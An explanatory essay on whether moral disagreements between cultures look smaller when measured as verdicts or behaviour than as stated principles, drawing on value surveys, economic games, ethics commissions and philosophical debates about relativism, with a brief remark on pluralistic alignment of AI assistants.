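# Do moral disagreements between cultures shrink when measured in actions instead of principles?

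## What does it mean to measure a moral disagreement in principle or in action?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, because people disagree about which things are good and which are bad. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have since tried to measure how much cultures disagree about morality. Some ask people to rate the importance of values such as honesty, some describe a case and collect opinions on it, and some hand out real money and record who keeps it. A hopeful idea is that people who disagree about principles will agree about what to do. Whether they do depends a good deal on what researchers compare and how they count disagreements.

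Leila and Piet live in different countries, and each finds a wallet on the pavement with cash and an address inside. Leila thinks she should return it because keeping it would be a kind of theft. Piet doesn't care much about property, but he feels for the owner, whom he imagines searching for it. They also disagree more generally, since Leila puts honesty above loyalty to family and friends and Piet does the opposite. Each walks to the address and returns the wallet.

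Do they disagree? About the reasons, yes, and about the ranking of honesty and loyalty. About what to do with the wallet, no.

### Four levels of comparison

A *justification* is the reason a person gives for a verdict or a principle. Leila's is ownership and Piet's is the owner's distress. Philosophers disagree about justifications too. Utilitarians hold that an action is right because of the welfare it produces, while Kantians appeal to duties such as never using a person merely as a means. People who give different justifications may or may not share a conclusion. Researchers study justifications through interviews and tests of moral reasoning. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of ways to measure moral decision-making, cites an earlier survey that counted 21 such measures, with the Defining Issues Test among the most common. People who take that test read a dilemma, then rate and rank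 considerations that might bear on it. The test is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning matures in stages, so it grades reasons as well as recording them, and two people can get different scores without disagreeing about anything in particular.

A *stated principle* is a general value or rule that a person endorses in words. Researchers usually measure stated principles with a value questionnaire. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, use one that lists 56 or 57 values, each followed by a short explanatory phrase. Respondents rate every value as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers then average the ratings into ten broader types, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They define values as goals that hold across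 situations, so the questionnaire doesn't ask about specific cases like the wallet. The ratings show how people prioritize their values. Leila would rate honesty above loyalty, and Piet would do the reverse.

Questionnaires about values can mislead in two ways. People may endorse values they don't live by, a worry that Schwartz and Bardi raise and try to address by checking ratings against behaviour. People may also agree on a general word but understand it differently. Nearly everyone values courage if it means facing a difficulty for the sake of some good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out, but a warrior and a pacifist will apply the word to very different conduct. If courage is defined narrowly, as the virtue of a soldier facing death in battle, the pacifist may no longer value it. The amount of agreement a questionnaire finds therefore depends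 partly on how abstract its items are.

A *verdict* is a person's judgment that an act in a particular case is right, wrong or acceptable. Researchers collect verdicts by describing a case briefly and asking, for example, whether it was wrong for someone who found a wallet to keep the cash and post the empty wallet back. Many of the best-known cases are sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether one person may be killed or harmed to save several. Philosophers disagree about what it means for two verdicts to conflict. Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, see two beliefs that cannot both be true, while non-cognitivists see two opposed attitudes, such as desires that cannot both be satisfied. This dispute is less of a problem for measurement than it may seem, because the two camps largely agree on which cases count as typical moral disagreements.

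More importantly, a difference in verdicts need not have a moral source. Suppose the police in Leila's town return lost wallets to their owners and the police in Piet's town keep the cash. Leila will say that a finder ought to take a wallet to the police, and Piet will say that only a fool would. Both want the owner to get the wallet back. A *fundamental disagreement* is one that would remain if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Counting differences in verdicts doesn't separate fundamental disagreements from those that arise only because the police behave differently.

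*Behaviour* is what a person does when the choice has real consequences. In a field experiment, researchers arrange a situation in ordinary life, for instance by handing in "lost" wallets at front desks and seeing which are returned. In an economic game, people divide, give, keep or contribute real money under fixed rules. The simplest is the Dictator Game, in which one player splits a sum with a recipient who has no say. The stakes in such games range from a few minutes' pay to a day's wages or more, according to *Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020), which defends them on the ground that it is much easier to say that one always shares than to give up half a day's wages.

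One game they describe is quite similar to the wallet example. A player receives 30 coins, two cups and a die with three sides of one colour and three of another. The player keeps the money in one cup, and the money in the other goes to someone in a distant community. For each coin, the player, who is alone, silently picks a cup and a colour, then rolls the die. If the colour comes up, the coin goes into the chosen cup; if not, it goes into the other one. Honest players will average 15 coins in each cup. A single player who ends up with 19 hasn't necessarily cheated, but if a whole village averages 19, some people have been breaking the rule.

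The privacy is deliberate. In daily life people act under obligations, shortages and their neighbours' scrutiny, and Pisor and colleagues distinguish what people do under these constraints from what they would do with few of them. Games can reduce the constraints by keeping the recipient anonymous, or restore social ties by showing a photograph of a known neighbour. Critics object that anonymous dealings are rare in small communities and that players given a bare description of the task may imagine all sorts of situations. Pisor and colleagues accept these limits but reply that no experiment or period of observation generalises to every setting. That seems right, but it means that "behaviour" includes both what Piet does alone at midnight and what he does on a busy street.

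The word "action" thus covers two levels, verdict and behaviour, and getting from one to the other takes several steps. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a view on which acting morally takes more than a correct judgment. Leila has to first notice that someone's welfare is at stake, then judge that she should return the wallet, choose that over keeping it, and persist when nobody answers the door. If she fails at any point after the judgment, her behaviour won't match her verdict.

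Disagreements in principle and in action also differ in form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes disagreement over what to believe from disagreement over what to do. People can accept a claim, reject it or suspend judgment, but they can only perform an act or not perform it. Its example is a doctor who cannot decide between surgery and medication, and who has in effect chosen against surgery while she delays. Likewise, someone who finds a wallet and never decides whether to return it has kept it.

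Measuring actions instead of opinions can therefore hide a difference or create one. Suppose Leila is certain that she should return the wallet and Piet leans only slightly that way. Both return it, so their actions don't show how much their convictions differ. If Piet's neighbour leans slightly towards keeping it, the neighbour and Piet have nearly identical convictions, but only Piet returns the wallet.

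Survey instruments sometimes combine these levels. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, an article on a survey of traits such as patience, trust and altruism, scores altruism from two items. In one, respondents rate their willingness to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. In the other, they say how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros. The researchers chose the items, and weighted them at about 37 and 63 per cent, according to how well they predicted choices in experiments with real money. The score is still a proxy for behaviour and not a direct measure of it, because it combines a general self-description with an imagined choice, and respondents don't give away any actual money.

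### What "shrinks" can mean

Researchers who compare two countries at two levels and report a smaller difference at one of them could mean at least four things.

They may mean a smaller *between-country share*: the part of all variation among individuals that is accounted for by which country they live in, from 0 to 100 per cent. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, put the question behind it well: how far do priorities vary across countries, and how far do individuals within a country share them? The formula is

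between-country share = variance of the country means ÷ total variance among individuals

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine two countries with six people each, all of whom say how wrong it is to keep a found wallet, from 0 to 10. In Leila's country the answers are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6. In Piet's they are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of 4. The mean of all twelve is 5.

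Each country mean lies 1 point from the overall mean, so the variance of the country means is (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. For the total variance, take each person's distance from 5, square it and add up: the squares come to 16 in each country, 32 in all, and 32 ÷ 12 is about 2.67. The share is 1 ÷ 2.67, or 37.5 per cent. The remaining 62.5 per cent is variation among compatriots. (With countries of unequal size, each mean counts in proportion to the number of people behind it. Many studies report a close relative, the intraclass correlation, which comes to nearly the same figure when each country supplies many respondents.)

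If Leila's compatriots instead answer 2, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 10 and Piet's answer 0, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8, the country means are still 6 and 4, but the total variance rises to about 7.67 and the share drops to 13 per cent. The two countries are closer in one sense, because nationality now accounts for less of the variation in answers, but the twelve people disagree with each other more than they did. A falling share is good news only for someone worried about differences between countries in particular, and noise in the answers can also lower it.

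Two groups *agree in order* when they rank a set of cases the same way, and they *agree in level* when the same proportion of each group accepts each case. Suppose 45 per cent of people in Leila's country accept keeping a wallet with no name in it, 12 per cent accept keeping one with an address, and 1 per cent accept keeping one after the owner has come asking. In Piet's country the figures are 70, 30 and 5 per cent. The order is the same in both countries, so the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for matching ones, would be 1. But the countries agree poorly in level, which would matter to a traveller who had just dropped a wallet. They are 25 percentage points apart on the nameless wallet, and a majority accepts keeping it only in Piet's country.

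Researchers who study values often deliberately remove differences in the overall level of ratings. Schwartz and Bardi shift each sample's averages to centre on 4.00, because people in some countries simply use higher numbers than people in others. The correction is sensible, but it makes a country whose people hold every value more strongly indistinguishable from one whose people just give higher ratings.

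Finally, "shrinks" may mean that the parties would choose differently in fewer cases. To measure this, one lists situations and counts those in which their choices differ. Leila and Piet make the same choice about a stranger's wallet. But if a brother has found the wallet, means to keep it, and asks them to tell the owner they never saw it, Leila refuses and Piet reluctantly lies. Their different rankings of honesty and loyalty, which didn't matter in the first case, determine what they do in the second. The count therefore depends on which situations are listed. It also gives trivial and disastrous differences the same weight, so it needs to be paired with a measure of regret, meaning how much worse an outcome is, by one party's values, than the best that was available.

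### Why the depth of disagreement matters

The answer bears on an old philosophical debate about moral relativism. Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the further claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the descriptive claim does not establish the metaethical one, since the parties might still be able to settle their differences by reasoning. But most arguments for metaethical relativism start from the descriptive claim, so they would lose their basis if it were false.

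Critics of relativism have often expected the opposite, that disagreement shrinks when measured in principles. They concede that practices differ but say that the underlying principles are shared. People everywhere want to promote human welfare, on this view, but they live in different circumstances or believe different things about them. Many disputes would then resemble Leila and Piet's quarrel over the police. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that this explains some disputes but not others, such as whether one may eat animals or sacrifice an innocent person for the sake of a hundred more.

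*Moral Disagreement is Universal* (2018), an essay published by ProSocial World, by contrast, treats moral principles as what divides people. It looks for consensus in people's shared concern for one another's welfare and in prohibitions that benefit almost everyone, such as those on stealing and unprovoked killing. Its practical question is which acts people can agree to prohibit. But compassion is itself rather general, and the essay also says that people in every society disagree, often violently, about which actions are immoral. Both sides can therefore find agreement by choosing a convenient level of generality.

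The question matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because users in many countries may bring the same problem to the same assistant. If users differ only in their justifications, the assistant can advise all of them to return the wallet, and its designers need to take care only over the explanation. If they differ in their verdicts on the brother's request, no single piece of advice will suit everyone, and the designers must decide whether the answer should vary with the user, and within what limits. Designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ is called pluralistic alignment. A designer who consults only value questionnaires and one who consults only economic games could reach quite different estimates of how much disagreement to plan for, even for the same two countries.

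## Can people agree on what to do while disagreeing on why, and the reverse?

Lawyers and philosophers were debating this question long before researchers used questionnaires to compare dozens of countries. Some had served on committees where colleagues who would never share a theory kept signing the same recommendations. Others noticed, from reading anthropologists, that peoples who seem to care about the same things act on those concerns very differently. In this debate, "action" nearly always means a verdict, often one that a group must reach together, and only occasionally means behaviour.

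### Agreeing on the conclusion

The most quoted example comes from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who championed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In *Man and the State* (1951), Maritain recalled that people with sharply opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. As quoted in the Catholic Herald, they explained that "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

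Maritain thought that reasons mattered. People want to assent only to what is true, so each needs a justification. But their justifications come from rival religions and philosophies, and demanding a common one will start a quarrel. Maritain considered his own justification the only sound one, yet he was happy to work with people who thought the same of theirs, since they could still share convictions about what to do.

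In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, sent out a questionnaire on the philosophical basis of human rights, and Maritain introduced the volume that printed some of the replies. The anthropologist Mark Goodale went through the archives and found that the survey supports a more modest conclusion than the one scholars drew half a century later, when they cited it as proof that every culture already contained the principles of the Declaration. UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires and got about sixty replies, Goodale reports in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). Most members of the UN commission drafting the Declaration had apparently never heard of the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report or using it in the drafting.

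The people UNESCO approached did not all agree either. The British art historian Herbert Read replied that words like "rights" and "freedoms" could not cross borders without misunderstanding. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer formally because he thought the age of general resolutions about liberty was over. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* prints several such refusals and calls it implausible that the survey demonstrated the universality of human rights. Maritain had no direct part in making the Declaration, according to the historian Samuel Moyn in *On the champions of human rights*. The 1948 vote is better evidence of agreement than the survey, though only of agreement among governments.

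The governments agreed on stated principles, such as a right to free expression, and states that voted for that right have since disagreed about which speakers they may imprison. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre dismissed natural rights as fictions in *After Virtue* (1981) and complained that the UN gave no good reasons for asserting them. Even someone who accepts natural rights might worry that two people who derive "freedom" from incompatible theories may mean different things by it. Maritain's example supports the claim that people can share a fairly general principle without sharing its justification, but it doesn't show that they would reach the same verdict on a particular case.

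In 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress set up a national commission on the ethics of research on human beings. Its eleven members had to recommend what researchers could do to children, prisoners and other vulnerable people. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, noticed that the commissioners usually agreed, even about quite detailed recommendations, but "could not agree why they agreed" (quoted in Benjamin, 1995, *The Value of Consensus*). When they explained their reasons, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones.

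Toulmin and one of the commissioners, Albert Jonsen, drew on this experience to defend casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from case to case. In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin (1988) argue that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of cruelty, fairness or lying, which even a small child "knows at a glance". People then judge a new case by asking which clear example it most resembles and whether the differences matter. For example, keeping a wallet that has lain in a ditch for ten years is less clearly theft than keeping one whose owner is standing in front of you, and a person can compare the two without a theory of property. If moral thinking works this way, we can expect people to agree on many cases and disagree about the principles they later draw from them.

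The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who was hired to write the commission's best-known document, the Belmont Report, remembers a different pattern. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 oral-history interview by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he recalls "complete agreement" on the three phrases that the report, a short statement of the commission's principles, was to explain: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. When he asked the staff director what they meant, the director wasn't sure, and wasn't sure that the commissioners were either.

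So the commissioners agreed on the most abstract words and on most of the detailed recommendations, but they had no shared account of what the words required or which principle should take priority when two conflicted. Toulmin conceded in a separate interview for HHS that the commissioners were too easily satisfied with general formulations and hadn't thought enough about how to balance them. Jonsen says in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that they believed as principlists, people who reason down from principles, but worked as casuists.

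They didn't always agree on cases, either. In *Children and Clinical Research*, Beauchamp (2006) recalls that the commission stalled for about a year over research that exposes children to risk without any prospect of helping them. One side warned that a strict limit would stop research on childhood diseases. The other objected to using children, who cannot consent, for the good of science. The majority eventually allowed such research if the risk was only slightly more than minimal, the procedures resembled ones the children had already been through, and the research was likely to yield important knowledge about their condition.

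Two of the eleven commissioners, a physician and a lawyer, dissented and attacked the majority's reasoning. They said it justified a burden on sick children purely by its usefulness to others. Beauchamp thinks they read the argument correctly, though he denies that usefulness was the majority's only commitment. The dissent is a difficulty for the view that people who agree on what to do need not settle their reasons. Commissioners with different principles could agree as long as those principles supported the same verdict, but here they supported different verdicts and the commissioners split.

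### Theories of convergence

John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is often cited as a case of people agreeing on what to do while disagreeing on why, but it doesn't quite fit, because the people in it also agree on principles of justice. Rawls, an American political philosopher, asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he answered that each citizen may find support for the same conception of justice in their own outlook. One person supports it on religious grounds, as Benjamin explains, and another because of Kant or Mill. Rawls wanted this agreement to be more stable than a truce. People who keep a truce because they are weak will break it once they are strong, but citizens who accept the principles for their own moral reasons still have grounds to keep them when they gain power.

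The citizens Rawls describes share principles for a society's basic institutions, such as equal liberties, but they may still disagree about whether a particular law violates them. Critics add that Rawls counts only "reasonable" outlooks, and that he describes reasonable people partly as those willing to live with others on fair terms. The consensus therefore follows partly from the definition. That may be fine in a theory of what citizens owe each other, but it's a poor basis for estimating how much people actually disagree.

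In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judges can settle a case by agreeing on the outcome, and on a modest reason for it, without settling larger theoretical questions. Suppose a customer finds a wallet on the floor of a shop, the owner never comes back, and three judges must decide who keeps it. One thinks possession gives the finder a right, another wants to reward people for handing things in, and the third is following an earlier case. They can all sign a short opinion in favour of the customer. Sunstein argues that such agreements save busy judges time, and also spare the losing side from hearing that its deepest convictions are false and let the law change later without anyone having to overturn a theory.

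Then someone repairing the floorboards of a private house finds a wallet under them. The finder may still win under the possession theory, but the third judge hesitates because the earlier case was about a place open to the public. The short opinion in that case is little help, since it leaves out which feature of the shop mattered. Ronald Dworkin, Sunstein's best-known critic on this point, argued in *In Praise of Theory* (1997) that judges can't tell whether two cases are alike without some view of the principle behind them, and that a hard enough challenge can force any judge to turn to theory. Sunstein accepts that theory is sometimes necessary and that people can agree on an unjust outcome. He still claims that judges usually don't need theory, which seems right for a steady run of similar cases and much less so for new ones.

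Sunstein also noticed the opposite pattern. People may accept an abstract rule, such as a constitutional guarantee of free speech, because it doesn't yet commit them to anything in particular. When a constitution is adopted, it is hard to tell whether its supporters deeply agree or have only postponed their disagreement.

The environmental philosopher Bryan Norton went further and predicted agreement. Environmentalists have long argued over whether nature matters only because people need and enjoy it or also for its own sake. Norton's convergence hypothesis, in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), is that the two camps will support broadly the same policies, provided that the human-centred camp considers the full range of human values into the indefinite future and the other camp has a consistent account of nature's value. Their policies would converge because people and wildlife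 depend on the same ecological systems. For example, a duck hunter and a birdwatcher may disagree about ducks, but both need the marsh where the ducks live.

The philosopher Brian Steverson objected in 1994 that the hunter and the birdwatcher may agree only if the marsh is useful to people. Some species have no known human use and can be expensive to save. A thoughtful human-centred planner will let a few of them go, while someone who thinks every species has value in itself will resist. Norton answered that the hypothesis is an empirical claim about real policies, so imaginary extinctions can't refute it. That's fair, but the hypothesis then depends heavily on its provisos. If a dispute over a dam persists, Norton can always say that the dam's supporters haven't looked far enough ahead. The environmental philosopher Katie McShane grants convergence on policy for the sake of argument, but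 says it still matters whether nature has value in itself, because the question concerns how people should feel about nature as well as how they should treat it. Someone who loves a forest for its own sake relates to it differently from someone who values its timber, even if both vote to make it a park.

### One principle, different verdicts

In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), the psychologist Karl Duncker argues that people can share a principle and still disagree about actions, because they judge an act by what they take it to be, and the same outward act can be a different thing in two societies. Medieval moralists condemned lending at interest because they had in mind a needy neighbour borrowing to eat, and charging him looked like exploitation. In a commercial economy, the borrower invests the loan and makes a profit, so the lender's claim to part of it looks fair. On Duncker's account,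 the purpose of lending changed while people's view of exploitation stayed the same.

In *Social Psychology* (1952), Solomon Asch discusses societies in which children kill their ageing parents. Where people believe that they will live for ever in the next world in the state of health they had at death, a son believes that waiting until his father is feeble would leave him feeble for ever. The son and a visitor horrified by the killing may both think that children should look after their parents.

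The standard example is infanticide. In the textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), James Rachels considers older reports that Inuit parents sometimes killed healthy newborns, especially girls. He notes that food was scarce, mothers nursed for years, and a family on the move could carry only so many infants. Hunting killed many men, so parents who needed hunters had a reason to prefer boys. Parents also tried to have another family adopt the child first. Rachels concludes that they cared for their children as other parents do, and killed some because they could not keep them all alive.

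These arguments explain how people can share principles but disagree about actions, but they treat two different causes as one. Asch's son has a different belief from his visitor, whereas Rachels's parents are in a different situation. If the visitor would accept the killing in those circumstances after learning about the food and the distances, then he and the parents agree about that case. They only seemed to disagree because someone asked them both about "infanticide" without describing the circumstances. So some of the evidence that people disagree about actions arises because researchers sometimes compare different actions.

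The visitor may instead think that parents should share the hunger and let no child be killed deliberately, or he may object to choosing girls. The principle "care for your children" doesn't settle either question. It's so general that almost any family practice could be said to follow it, so Rachels has to show that the parents were actually guided by it, as well as that it fits what they did. Hardship also doesn't explain all infanticide. In ancient Greece and Rome, some families exposed infants they could have fed. Duncker, Asch and Rachels have shown that different verdicts can come from a shared principle, but how often they do is an empirical question.

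Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, found that voters within a single country agreed on principles but disagreed on how to apply them. They interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between about 95 and 98 per cent agreed with each of several abstract statements, for instance that democracy is the best form of government and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. The same voters came nowhere near that level of agreement on any of ten specific statements. About 44 per cent would let an admitted Communist give a speech in favour of communism in their city, and about 49 per cent rejected the idea that only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum. Only 21 per cent opposed restricting a vote on tax-funded projects to taxpayers. The highest figure for a democratic answer was about 81 per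 cent, for letting a legally elected Black mayor take office.

Some of this gap depends on how the researchers interpreted democracy. They counted a taxpayers-only vote as a breach of the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. A respondent could reply that those who pay should decide, and see no breach. But that reply is a disagreement about what the principle requires, so it moves the division from particular cases to the principle without removing it. The gap is hard to explain away altogether, and it's what one would expect if people could endorse the principles without committing themselves to much.

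About two in five of the Tallahassee voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months earlier a Black candidate had campaigned for the office, and white residents had made no effort to stop him. The voters agreed almost unanimously on principles and disagreed about specific cases, but they let the campaign go ahead. Prothro and Grigg thought that habit and apathy kept people from acting on their undemocratic opinions. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would have badly underestimated the disagreement.

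Specialists can also agree on principles they wrote themselves and still disagree about how to apply them. In 1991 the ethics committee of the network that oversees organ transplants in the United States drew up principles for allocating organs. Benjamin reports that its members differed personally over medical benefit and fairness but agreed to give the two equal status for the purposes of policy. The drafting subcommittee then split 3 to 2 in a straw vote on whether alcoholics who had stopped drinking should compete for livers on equal terms with other patients. The final document listed the arguments on both sides but did not settle the question.

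### Which disagreements are fundamental?

A committee that splits 3 to 2 over how to allocate donor livers may be disagreeing about fairness or about how long the patients will survive, and only the disagreement about fairness could be a fundamental moral one.

Testing this means ruling out other explanations one at a time. Different circumstances may explain why one society accepts polygamy and another doesn't, and some disputes over the death penalty come from different beliefs about its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and lack of reflection. Self-interest may well explain why ethics is more contentious than chemistry, since people usually have more to lose from the answer to a moral question. Derek Parfit, who hoped that moral views would converge, pointed out that people haven't been doing moral philosophy free of religious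 constraint for very long.

With a list like that, a determined optimist can explain away almost anything. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, therefore went to look for a disagreement that would survive. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about right and wrong. He learned that children would catch birds, tie them to strings and play with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults saw little wrong with it. Many white Americans did. Brandt checked for beliefs that might account for the difference. Perhaps the Hopi thought that birds feel no pain, or that a dead bird gets its reward in an afterlife. Brandt found nothing of the kind, and concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering. (An American who winces at the bird on the string may have had chicken for lunch, so a comparison of behaviour might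 have come out differently.)

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubts that anyone could establish that a moral disagreement is fundamental. To know that the Hopi and the visitors were judging the same act, Brandt would have needed to know everything it meant to each group, and a few informants can't supply that or speak for a whole people. She is right that Brandt could have missed a relevant belief. But her objection applies equally to claims of agreement. If an outsider can never tell whether an act means the same thing to two peoples, then Rachels can't tell whether Inuit parents meant the same by "care" as parents in Alabama do. Brandt's work is best treated as some evidence of a fundamental disagreement, from one community and mostly on one subject.

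In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias rely on experiments instead. To explain why certain kinds of violence are more common among white men in the American South than in the North, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett had proposed that the South has a *culture of honour*, which permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many of the South's early settlers descended from herders in places such as Scotland, where a herder known for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle.

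In one field experiment, Cohen and Nisbett wrote to employers across the United States as a job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West answered the killer more warmly and helpfully than northern employers did. Replies to the car thief were much the same everywhere, which suggests that southerners weren't just kinder to criminals in general. The replies count as behaviour, since the employers thought they were dealing with a real person.

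Doris and Plakias argue that the difference would probably survive ideal conditions. Northern and southern employers read the same letter, and it's hard to name a fact that one group knew and the other didn't. But a southerner may believe, perhaps correctly, that a man who lets such an insult pass will suffer for it, in which case part of the difference lies in the local consequences, as with Rachels's parents. The attitude may also not withstand scrutiny. The philosopher David Brink counts a failure to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs as a shortcoming, and nobody has had Cohen and Nisbett's employers reflect this way. Doris and Plakias acknowledge that their case is tentative.

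Nobody has said clearly when a person has reflected enough, which is a problem for Brink's reply. Philosophers reflect on moral questions professionally and still disagree. They also disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or informs it, which matters a good deal when the subject is insults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental will be premature until philosophers settle what counts as an error. That applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. The honour studies give firmer support to a narrower claim about cultures, that people given the same case, described in the same words, can respond differently depending on where they live.

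### Abstraction, facts and the need to decide

The two patterns seem to conflict mainly because their advocates start from different levels of generality. Maritain and Toulmin compared conclusions with the grand theories behind them. Those theories are meant to contradict each other, so people will seem to agree more about almost anything more specific. Prothro and Grigg compared applications with slogans, which rule out so little that people will seem to disagree more about almost anything more specific. For example, everyone accepts "respect for persons", but fewer people accept that "respect for persons forbids risky research on a child who won't benefit".

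Agreeing on the facts usually helps resolve a moral disagreement, and it would end the quarrel between Asch's son and his visitor if either could be persuaded about the next world. But it can also end an agreement. Two people might both oppose the death penalty, one because the state should never kill and the other because she thinks executions don't deter murder. Convincing evidence that executions deter murder wouldn't move the first but might turn the second into a supporter. Their agreement depends on her belief about deterrence, and the agreement between Norton's hunter and birdwatcher about the marsh depends on factual beliefs in the same way. It is harder to say whether such agreements would survive large changes in circumstances.

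Having to make a joint decision also gives people a reason to settle for less than they want. In the 1980s, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had to advise on research on human embryos. Some people thought an embryo had the moral status of an adult, while others gave it far less weight and expected large medical benefits. The majority recommended allowing research only up to 14 days after fertilisation. Benjamin calls this a compromise rather than a true consensus, because members could endorse the rule while still believing it was wrong. They agreed on what the committee should say, but if asked privately whether research on a ten-day-old embryo was acceptable, they might have divided as before.

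The need for a decision doesn't always produce agreement. Benjamin also describes a hospital committee that tried for two years to write a policy on blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids transfusions. Some members thought that these women had the same right to refuse as any other adult Witness. Some physicians couldn't in good conscience stand by, because they regarded the fetus as a second patient. The committee finally gave up and described the competing principles instead. It didn't have to agree, because it could leave the decision to the patient and clinician.

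Groups under pressure can also reach agreement by using vaguer, more general language. When a US presidential commission considered access to health care in the early 1980s, its staff wanted to speak of a right to care, but most of the commissioners didn't. The commission settled on a "societal obligation" to provide access. Many people would very likely have endorsed that phrase on a questionnaire, but critics complained that it took a useful political weapon from the poor and concealed a real dispute about justice.

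Committees thus reach agreement through a mix of bargaining, careful wording and omission. Survey respondents answer alone and don't have to satisfy anyone else, so a survey can pick up disagreements that a committee would have negotiated away. But it can also miss disagreements that appear only when someone has to make a real decision, such as the one about the liver.

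## How much do cultures differ in the values they state?

Surveys should give a clearer picture than committee reports of what people in different countries say they value, because respondents don't have to bargain with colleagues over their answers. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of thousands of people. The results support both the claim that people nearly everywhere rank broad values in much the same order and the claim that countries' values have moved further apart since the 1980s. Both claims seem to be right, even though they sound incompatible, largely because the researchers asked about different things.

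### What the questionnaires ask

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the most widely used value questionnaires. A typical item in the original Schwartz Value Survey is the word "equality", explained as "equal opportunity for all". Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract words on a long numerical scale, with no context, is unsuitable for some of the world's population. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person and asks respondents how similar that person is to them. One portrait begins "It is important to this person to be rich".

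The World Values Survey has interviewed samples of adults in dozens of countries since 1981. Two kinds of question are useful here. In one, respondents choose from a list up to five qualities that children should learn, such as obedience and responsibility. In the other, they rate how justifiable an act is, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Choosing obedience means endorsing a stated principle, while rating divorce is closer to giving a verdict, although the question describes a kind of act rather than a particular case. The question on abortion, for example, doesn't mention how far along the pregnancy is or why the woman wants to end it.

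Moral psychologists often use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one item, respondents rate how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to their judgments of right and wrong. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is that hard-working people should end up with more. Two people who both scored high on fairness in the old version may disagree in the new one, so some of the old agreement may have come from how broad the word "fairness" is.

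### A ranking that most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 nations and college students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone, including outsiders), and power ranked last.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement, so the researchers checked how well it described each country. They correlated each sample's ratings of the ten value types with the average ratings of the other samples in the set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The lowest correlation among the representative samples was 0.80, for Chile.

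Black African samples were the main exception. Their teachers and students ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. African student samples correlated only 0.73 with the worldwide average but 0.94 with the average of the other African samples, which suggests that they shared a different ranking. Some of the difference from the worldwide average may be noise, because the answers in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, didn't clearly separate all ten value types. The teacher set included only five African nations and the student set six, and the only African sample in the representative set was of white South Africans. The ranking might have looked somewhat less universal if Schwartz and Bardi had sampled more African nations.

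Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what societies need from their members. Families and small groups fall apart if people don't cooperate, so parents teach helpfulness and honesty early and often. Concern for outsiders matters once people work and study with strangers, but it can threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict, so it ranks a little lower. They consider this explanation plausible but don't claim to have tested it.

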